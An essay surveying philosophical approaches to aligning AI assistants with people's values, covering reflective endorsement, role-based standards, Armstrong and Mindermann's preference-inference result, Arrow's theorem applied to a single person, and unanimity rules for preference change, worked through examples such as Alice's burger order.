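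Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the approach in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that aligning an AI with its user's intentions, or making it helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance and the wrong kind of justification, because it doesn't explain why the people affected should accept what the AI does. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process for handling people's claims, which differ from their preferences. Ruth's husband may badly want her assistant to report her doubts to him, but his wanting it gives the assistant no reason to do so unless he has a legitimate claim to know.

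### What makes a good assistant?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that different AI systems need different standards. They point out that the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it themselves. Developers who describe this as matching human preferences are in effect already teaching the AI the standards of a particular job, and the researchers think they should do so explicitly. In the researchers' view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate those standards.

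They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or pretend to know which option is better when a choice is hard. It understands that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. It lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

This ideal supports both answers to Alice's second request. Her values may take priority over her order for fast food, but the assistant must also respect her autonomy. Being more specific about the assistant's role helps to choose between them. When Alice told the assistant to refuse junk food, she asked it to act less like a waiter and more like a coach. A good coach would remind her of her goal and ask what had changed, but a client can always dismiss her coach. By that standard, the assistant should challenge Alice once, then order the burger if she says the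 coaching is over.

Standards for a role also need the agreement of people outside it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy an AI that could reproduce copyrighted stories. Counting users' preferences would favour allowing this, but copyright holders could reasonably object, so it might be fairer to give them a veto. This reasoning is contractualist, meaning that the aim is to find rules that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

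If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using rules they would hypothetically agree on, or letting each person run her own system where it hardly affects anyone else. Separate systems would work well for inner coherence, because Marta can switch off a limit on her conflicts without harming anyone else. Hypothetical agreement is harder, because someone has to specify how informed, calm and equal the imagined parties are, which brings back the problem of choosing ideal conditions.

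### Values with reasons attached

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the criticism to meta-preferences. A designer who wants to correct someone's preferences can't find the right conditions for doing so in a ranking, even one that includes preferences about preferences, so she has to bring in ideas about flourishing or authenticity from elsewhere. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which distinguish values from cravings, fads and slogans and represent how values support one another. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits the form of what people say but not its content.

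Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a process designed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A chatbot interviewed people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When the chatbot asked them to reflect, they described what they would pay attention to, for example whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would become wiser. The process combined their judgements into a graph that identifies the values the group considers wisest.

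In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is a lot of agreement on such a divisive subject, but it doesn't show that the winning values are wise or that people elsewhere would accept the process. The interview may also filter out a real disagreement. A participant might think that the Bible settles the matter and that mentors are useful only because they would say so too. If the process records his value as "consulting mentors", it omits his original objection. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical.

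Each of these proposals would replace a fixed list of constraints with something else, though probably not discard everything on the list.

| Proposal | In place of the list | What it would probably keep |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel | Principles that people with different moral views can accept | Protection from deception and secret manipulation |
| Gabriel and Keeling | Principles from a fair process for handling claims | Limits on influence that someone has a claim to be free from |
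| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Standards for each role, negotiated by those affected | Caution when unsure what someone wants, and room for her values to change |
| Edelman and colleagues | Structured models of people's values and how these can improve | Reflective endorsement, as a sign that a change in values is an improvement |

### A community that puts obedience first

Suppose Miriam belongs to a religious community whose members bring important decisions to their elders and regard second-guessing a ruling as vanity. Ruth learned to distrust her own judgement in particular, but Miriam thinks nobody should be the final judge of their own life. The elders have ruled that Miriam should give up playing music. She asks her assistant to help her comply, and not to ask how she feels about it.

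A defender of reflective endorsement can say that it doesn't tell Miriam how to live. She can reflect and still endorse obedience, as many devout people do, and religious traditions have their own reflective practices, such as examining one's conscience. The constraint also restricts the assistant, not the elders. Without such a rule, an assistant could draw Miriam away from her community through a long series of pleasant conversations, so traditional communities may need the protection more than anyone. Dropping the constraint would still leave her subject to other people's judgement, because the elders or a technology company would have more say over what the assistant does to her. Consulting Miriam herself seems less partisan than either.

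A critic can reply that letting Miriam obey because she approves makes her approval decisive, which is what her community denies. A vow should bind her even when she no longer approves, and an assistant that treats her approval as a condition turns the vow into a preference she can drop. If the assistant asks every month whether she still endorses the elders' ruling, it also teaches her that the decision is hers. Kanwal and Tran's version, which relies on hindsight, could justify an assistant that led her out of the community as long as she ended up glad, even though the community would count her gladness as part of the damage.

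The critic seems right that reflective endorsement isn't neutral if it makes individual approval the test of a good life. But Rawls's later work distinguished between principles for using power over people who disagree and ideals for the whole of life, which suggests a more modest version. In this version, a company seeks Miriam's approval because it has no right to steer her, and it takes no position on whether a life of reflection is better. Its assistant mustn't change what she cares about in ways she objects to, but it needn't encourage her to reconsider the ruling. Many traditional communities could accept this version, since it protects them too.

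Even the modest version isn't neutral once Miriam has doubts. If she privately asks how other people have left the community, the assistant can answer or refuse, and the elders may say that her doubts are their business. An assistant that answers treats leaving as her right. This is a liberal commitment, and a designer who makes it should defend it as one. The designer might argue that a community's authority over its members is hard to respect if they can't find out how to leave. Putting the issue to a vote doesn't avoid it, because giving Miriam her own vote already means rejecting the elders' claim to speak for her.

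### Who decides at present

In practice, AI companies choose these standards themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values it wants them to have. Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic, and accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills. Anthropic also wants Claude to favour independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason it gives is that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. Another is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing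 the same.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The 2025 versions forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them or leaving out relevant facts. OpenAI justifies this by appealing to intellectual freedom and users' right to make their own decisions. In October 2025 it added a section with instructions for its models to support people's ties to others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

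Edelman and colleagues, who wrote before Anthropic's 2026 constitution, criticise both companies for stating values in ordinary prose with no further structure. They imagine a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. An AI told to be helpful might supply the answers, refuse so that she learns, or explain only the concepts. Asking whether she would, on reflection, endorse relying on the AI narrows this down only somewhat, because she might be glad to have learned the material, or equally glad to have got through a compulsory course she never cared about.

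Employees of the two companies decided most of the content of these documents, with some outside input. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge possible answers from its models and compared their views with the Model Spec. It then made some changes to the Spec and declined to make others. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. Edelman and colleagues cite one rule from such exercises, "The AI should be fun", as too vague to apply consistently.

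All this is consultation, which falls well short of the negotiated agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. The companies decided whom to ask and which answers to act on, and they sell the products that the standards restrict. They do publish their reasons, which gives critics something specific to dispute. But a survey of 1,000 people might include nobody like Miriam, and if it included her, the others would outvote her. On a contractualist view, a single reasonable objection can be enough to reopen a rule, so the companies would have to seek out people like her and answer them.

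## Are the constraints uniquely correct?

A company that answered every reasonable objection might still find several sets of constraints acceptable. Kanwal and Tran accept that this is true of their own five constraints, since other sets would fit the same psychology. Even if everyone agreed on one set, there might be no single right answer about Alice's dinner.

| Question | How the answer could be no |
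|---|---|
| Is there one right set of constraints? | One set requires Alice's approval tonight and another requires it in a month, and both are defensible |
| Is there one right weighting? | Two designers use the same constraints but set different limits on conflict and influence |
| Is there one right reading of a given person? | Alice's behaviour fits both a love of burgers and a failed attempt to be healthy |
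| Is there one right choice? | The constraints permit both ordering the burger and asking her to wait |

Designers who disagree about which constraints are right can still agree on most choices. For example, a rule of honesty differs from epistemic integrity, but both forbid an assistant to tell Alice that burgers cure high blood pressure. Designers who agree on the constraints and their weights may still treat her differently if one reads her order as a lapse and the other as a change of mind.

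### Reading a person from her behaviour

Suppose an assistant could predict exactly what Alice would do in any situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the assistant still couldn't work out what she wants. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which includes all the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. Very different pairs can produce the same behaviour.

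| Reading of Alice | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what she does | She always picks the action with the highest score |
| Perfectly anti-rational | To do anything else | She always picks the action with the lowest score |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She would behave this way whatever she wanted |
| Ordinary | Health and some enjoyment | She is fairly sensible but gives in when tired |
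| Ordinary, reversed | Illness and misery | She makes the ordinary Alice's choices, by aiming at the opposite and failing |

Any reward function fits Alice's behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, Alice could have a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

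People usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a reading's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every reading has to generate Alice's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The perfectly rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings add only a line or two to that description, so they are about as simple as possible. Reversing the ordinary reading takes two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function, so the reversed reading is about as simple as the original.

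The ordinary reading is probably longer than the three extreme ones, because it must specify which of Alice's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is, and her behaviour doesn't supply that information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. They also concede that the results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the ordinary reading is very short.

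*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. But the choice between two readings of Alice that make the same predictions matters when an assistant acts on them, because one might lead it to protect her health and the other to ruin it.

### Which assumptions would help?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and otherwise err at random. This excludes the anti-rational Alice. But if Alice gives in every Friday, an AI using this assumption will treat the pattern as evidence that she wants to, because random errors wouldn't all fall on Fridays.

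A better assumption might be that shame and self-binding usually show what a person regards as a failure. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong considers a man who likes bacon and wants to be slim. He sometimes eats bacon, but he is ashamed of his lack of discipline and takes steps to stop himself. Given suitable assumptions, an AI can infer both preferences. It couldn't infer them from his behaviour alone, because everything he does, including taking precautions, would also fit the hypothesis that he is anti-rational and acts against his own preferences.

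Critics can reply that the necessary assumptions are modest. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) developed a method that starts by assuming a person is nearly rational and then adjusts its model of her planning to fit her systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version promising. Another approach treats biases as a sensible use of limited brainpower, given the environment in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which is false of people who use contraception.

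Another objection is that an AI could examine Alice's brain as well as her behaviour, which the theorem doesn't directly cover. A brain scan might show that nothing in her brain is aimed at making her ill. But somebody would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting and which as interference. For example, a scan that found both a craving and a plan wouldn't show which was the mistake.

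A commenter responding to Armstrong suggests that people's values seem messy mostly because people can't foresee consequences. If someone could live for a while with each result of a choice, her preference would become firmer and harder to manipulate. That is plausible for choosing a flat, but trying out the results helps less when the choice changes the person judging them.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions. Those assumptions are enough to reject the Alice who longs for illness. They may not settle whether her diet or her burger is the mistake, because people disagree about cases like that, and one person's answer may change with the order of the questions.

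### Which wish comes first?

Even if the assistant reads Alice correctly, her wishes about her own preferences can interfere with each other. Suppose she wants to be more consistent and also wants to keep her spontaneous wants. If the assistant starts with consistency, it helps her lose every want that clashes with her plans, and can then protect only the few that remain. If it starts with spontaneity, it protects all her wants, and she can become more consistent only by making looser plans.

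Armstrong's *Resolving human values* includes a method for such cases. Each value has a weight and can raise or lower the weights of other values. The AI puts the values in some order and adjusts each value's weight according to the values before it, never letting a weight fall below zero. Suppose consistency has a weight of 3 and spontaneity a weight of 2, and each lowers the other's weight by its own current weight.

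| Order | Consistency | Spontaneity |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency first | 3 | 2 − 3, raised to 0 |
| Spontaneity first | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The order determines whether consistency wins completely or loses. Armstrong has the AI average over all possible orders so that neither wish gains from coming first. Averaging seems fair, but it is a further choice. Alice might prefer the result of either order to a compromise in which she is a bit more consistent and a bit less spontaneous.

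According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Armstrong's later proposal sorts preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level. This would determine whether a craving or a wish about that craving comes first, but not which of Alice's two wishes does, because both are about her other preferences.

Armstrong thinks earlier attempts to combine people's values failed because they were too elegant. He aims for an adequate result, one that isn't disastrous by the person's current values and that gives a strongly held value a strong influence unless her other values strongly conflict with it. Several procedures could meet that standard and still give different answers about Alice's Fridays.

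### Combining three layers

The assistant also has to combine layers that rank the same options differently. Suppose Alice has a free evening and could (A) rest, (B) train for her marathon or (C) visit her mother.

| Layer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | A | B | C |
| Goals | B | C | A |
| Values | C | A | B |

As with the burger, pizza and salad, majority voting produces a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two layers to one. If the assistant compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the assistant could determine the result by choosing the order of the votes.

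Each option ranks first in one layer, second in another and last in the third, so any voting rule that treats all layers alike and all options alike must declare a tie.

Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about elections in 1951, and Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied it to a single person in *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (1986). (Faust complains that two souls live in his breast.) Applied to Alice's layers, Arrow's conditions are:

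- The method produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings the layers contain.
- If every layer ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the layers rank those two.
- No layer settles every comparison by itself.

With three or more options, no method meets all four conditions. Robert Vienneau suggests in *Election Paradoxes And Faustian Agents* (2015) that the study of a person's multiple selves could use voting procedures other than pairwise majority, though he isn't sure how plausible the results would be. One such procedure, the Borda count, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. In Alice's case, all three options get three points. But suppose her goals now rank resting above visiting her mother, with training still first. Resting then gets four points and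 beats training, which violates the third condition because no layer's ranking of resting against training has changed.

Some of the conditions are more compelling than others within one person. A dictator is objectionable in politics because other people have to live under his choices. If Alice's values settled every comparison, nobody else would have to live under them, and some philosophers would call it self-control. Still, Huckleberry Finn's conscience is a reason not to give any layer that power. Susan Hurley questioned whether a method has to handle every possible combination of rankings. How kind an act is depends on what the act is, so a ranking by kindness can't vary freely while the options stay the same. This argument seems right about values but is less convincing about cravings, which change from day to day.

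Allowing gaps in the rankings doesn't easily avoid the problem either. *Plural identities and preference formation* considers a person whose values sometimes don't determine which option is better. Under slightly modified conditions, one part of her identity still dictates, even over the comparisons it leaves incomplete.

The most useful escape is to compare strengths as well as ranks. The scores below keep every layer's ranking the same.

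| Option | Wants | Goals | Values | Total | Total if values count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rest | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| B: train | 2 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| C: visit her mother | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The cycle disappears, because totals always form a consistent ranking. But this replaces Arrow's problem with the problem of finding the right exchange rate between layers. Alice should train if a point is worth the same in every layer, and visit her mother if a point in the value layer is worth two in the others.

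### Standards for choosing standards

Alice could choose the exchange rate herself. If she is unsure about it, she may also be unsure how to resolve that uncertainty, and so on. Armstrong's method lets a person's values change the method, but it still uses the original procedure to weigh those values.

Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, shows that the standards' scores for each act in such a hierarchy sometimes converge on a precise value, given any finite set of acts. For this to happen, the scores must measure how strongly the standards favour each act, and the standards must meet some further conditions that are too weak to single out any one theory of how to decide. Even weaker conditions are enough if the hierarchy continues beyond every finite level.

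In a simplified example of how this could work, tonight's burger scores 0 by Alice's strict standard and 10 by her lenient one. At every later level, the strict score is 70 percent of the strict score from the level below plus 30 percent of the lenient score from that level. The lenient score is 40 percent of the strict score from the level below plus 60 percent of the lenient one.

| Level | Strict score | Lenient score | Gap |
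|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4.17 | 4.44 | 0.27 |

Both scores approach about 4.29, so Alice can compare the burger with a salad without deciding which standard is right. But the gap would stay at 10 if each standard used only its own earlier score, and the scores would keep swapping if each standard used only the other's.

Trammell's result suggests that an endless series of higher standards needn't leave Alice unable to decide. It doesn't show that everyone would reach the same score, since someone with different percentages would reach a different one. The result also concerns people who are uncertain about what they ought to do, whereas Marta, the novelist, is certain that she wants both solitude and company, and reflecting on standards need not change that. Probably few people have views more than a level or two up, so a designer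 would have to invent the views above that.

### Would everyone converge?

The regress would also stop if at least one norm applied to everyone, whatever they believed. Philosophers disagree about whether such norms exist and, if so, where they come from.

In *On What Matters* (2011), the moral realist Derek Parfit argues that some claims about what people have reason to do are true regardless of anyone's attitudes, such as the claim that we all have reason to avoid agony. He expected people to reach similar views if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. If they would still disagree deeply, he thought, it would be hard to believe that any of us can recognise such truths. He also tried to show that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles.

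If Parfit is right, designers who disagree about basic constraints are usually making some error they could in principle correct. Nobody meets his ideal conditions, so today's disagreements don't refute his view, but this also makes it hard to test. Deciding which influences count as distorting requires choosing among ideal conditions again. Realism doesn't guarantee a unique choice of constraints either. Parfit thought many comparisons of value are imprecise, so there might be no exact truth about how much conflict between layers is worth tolerating.

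Constitutivists such as Korsgaard expect all agents to share a core of constraints, but if that core is only the minimal coherence that acting requires, it does not determine most of the numbers a designer has to set.

Sharon Street denies that there has to be a common core of values. On her view, what a person has reason to value depends on that person's starting values and what follows from them, given the facts. People can still make mistakes, as Alice does if she avoids salad because of a false belief about lettuce. But nothing outside all of her values could show that they are all wrong.

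Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) asks realists how evolution relates to the independent truths about value they believe in. Natural selection has strongly shaped what people value, such as their children's survival. If these truths played no part in this, our values would match them only by an astonishing coincidence. If natural selection led us towards them, realists need to explain how recognising them helped our ancestors survive. A simpler explanation is that people who cared for their children left more descendants. Parfit replied that evolution gave us a general ability to respond to reasons, which we can use to discover truths that were no help to our ancestors, as we do in mathematics. This reply is stronger if moral reasoning resembles mathematics, which is part of what Street and Parfit disagree about.

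Parfit and Street also disagreed about one of Parfit's examples, a man who cares about future pain in the usual way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this plainly irrational. Street argues in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that if we imagine such a person in full and coherent detail, he looks extremely strange but not mistaken, and that evolution explains why we never meet anyone like him.

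This dispute makes only a limited difference to an AI designer. Because humans share an evolutionary history, Street can also predict that nearly all of them want to avoid agony and hardly any want their assistant to make them miserable. She and Parfit disagree mainly about the exceptions. If Samuel's refusal to weigh his faith against evidence follows from everything he values, Street would say that he has no reason to want epistemic integrity about his faith, while Parfit could say that he does. Even on Street's view, the designer may have her own reasons not to build an assistant that lies to him, but she couldn't tell him that he is making an error by his own standards.

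### Acting only when every standard agrees

A cautious response to several defensible standards is to act only when all of them approve. Carroll and colleagues define a version of this for changing preferences. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of cognitive state θ, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. So every version of the person that the AI could bring about must regard the policy as at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that it couldn't improve for one version without making it worse for another.

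In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Over ten steps, natural Bob scores being left alone at 100. Showing him conspiracy theories even once would cut this to −10, so he rejects every policy that shows him any. That seems a good result, but with the same numbers, the AI trainer wouldn't be allowed to nudge Diana off the couch.

The unanimity rule also isn't fully neutral, because it favors whatever the designer treats as inaction. Influenced Bob scores inaction at −1,000, the lowest total he could give, but the rule still selects it because inaction doesn't need anyone's approval. Suppose instead that a feed already shows conspiracy theories at every step and the designer treats that as the default. Influenced Bob would score the default at 1,000 and reject even one step without conspiracy theories, so the rule would leave the feed as it is.

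The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person who may never exist. If a more persuasive model could turn Alice into someone who despises healthy food, that possible Alice could block help with her diet, even if the assistant didn't intend to change her in that way. The rule would therefore allow an AI to help someone less as its ability to change her grew.

Carroll and colleagues think that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for a feed that might radicalise people, but less helpful for an assistant that Alice already uses, because ignoring her message also has consequences.

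Another problem with requiring every defensible set of constraints to agree is that there may be no default they all accept. For the man with an opioid addiction, a baseline of no AI involvement could forbid the help that a baseline of good treatment requires.

### Leaving the choice to the person, or accepting a range

The designer could instead let each person choose her own constraints. This works well enough for Marta, but Alice chose a strict assistant and now wants a lenient one, so the designer would still have to decide which of her preferences should set the constraints.

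A commenter on *A theory of human values*, another of Armstrong's proposals, worries instead that if an AI uses each person's present meta-preferences to determine what she ultimately wants, it could lock in her values before anyone understands how to reason well about such questions. The commenter would worry less if the person were someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. The worry is a good reason to keep such choices reversible, but a weak reason to let designers choose, since they haven't worked out how to reason about these questions either.

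Another response is to accept a range of sets of constraints, exclude the worst and let designers choose among the rest. A set that allows an assistant to lie to Alice to relieve her worries should be excluded, since almost any argument for having constraints is also an argument against that set. Carroll and colleagues note that people often help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory of whose preferences count, and they hope AI systems can do the same.

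Even if several sets of constraints are acceptable, the choice among them can still do harm. A company could pick whichever set sold the most burgers. It could also switch sets from evening to evening, so that Alice never knew whether her instructions would hold. To prevent these problems, a designer would have to give reasons for her choice, tell users about it in advance and stick to it.

### Two assistants for Alice

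Suppose two designers both forbid deception and any attempt to change what Alice cares about without her consent. They differ only about when she has to approve of how the assistant treats her. One limits her dissatisfaction tonight to at most 2 on a ten-point scale, and the other applies the same limit to her dissatisfaction in a month.

Alice asks for fast food on a Thursday evening. She has learned nothing new about her health, and she says she has thought it over. In this example, the assistant can predict her answers accurately.

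| Policy | Dissatisfaction tonight | Dissatisfaction in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Order whenever she asks | 0 | 4 |
| Remind her of her plan once, then order | 1 | 3 |
| Wait until the next day, then do as she says | 5 | 1 |
| Always refuse | 9 | 6 |

Under the set based on tonight, the assistant should remind her once and then order the burger. The assistant could also order without a reminder, but she would regret that more. Under the set based on the month ahead, it should tell her that it will follow her new instruction from tomorrow and that she is free to order the burger herself. No policy satisfies both sets, so requiring the assistant to satisfy both would leave it with no permitted option.

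Each decision has a good defence. The first respects an adult who is saying clearly what she wants, and one burger does little harm. The second gives her the kind of protection that most participants in the phone experiment chose and kept, a time limit whose changes took effect only the next day. If Alice has really changed her mind, waiting will annoy her a little, and she may have to order her own dinner. If she hasn't, ordering tonight removes a safeguard exactly when she wanted it.

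The designers would agree if Alice's doctor had just told her that the diagnosis was wrong. She would then probably have no regrets in a month, and both assistants should order the burger. As things stand, either decision is defensible. The assistant could have avoided much of the difficulty by asking her, when she gave her first instruction, whether she wanted to be able to cancel it at once or only from the following day.
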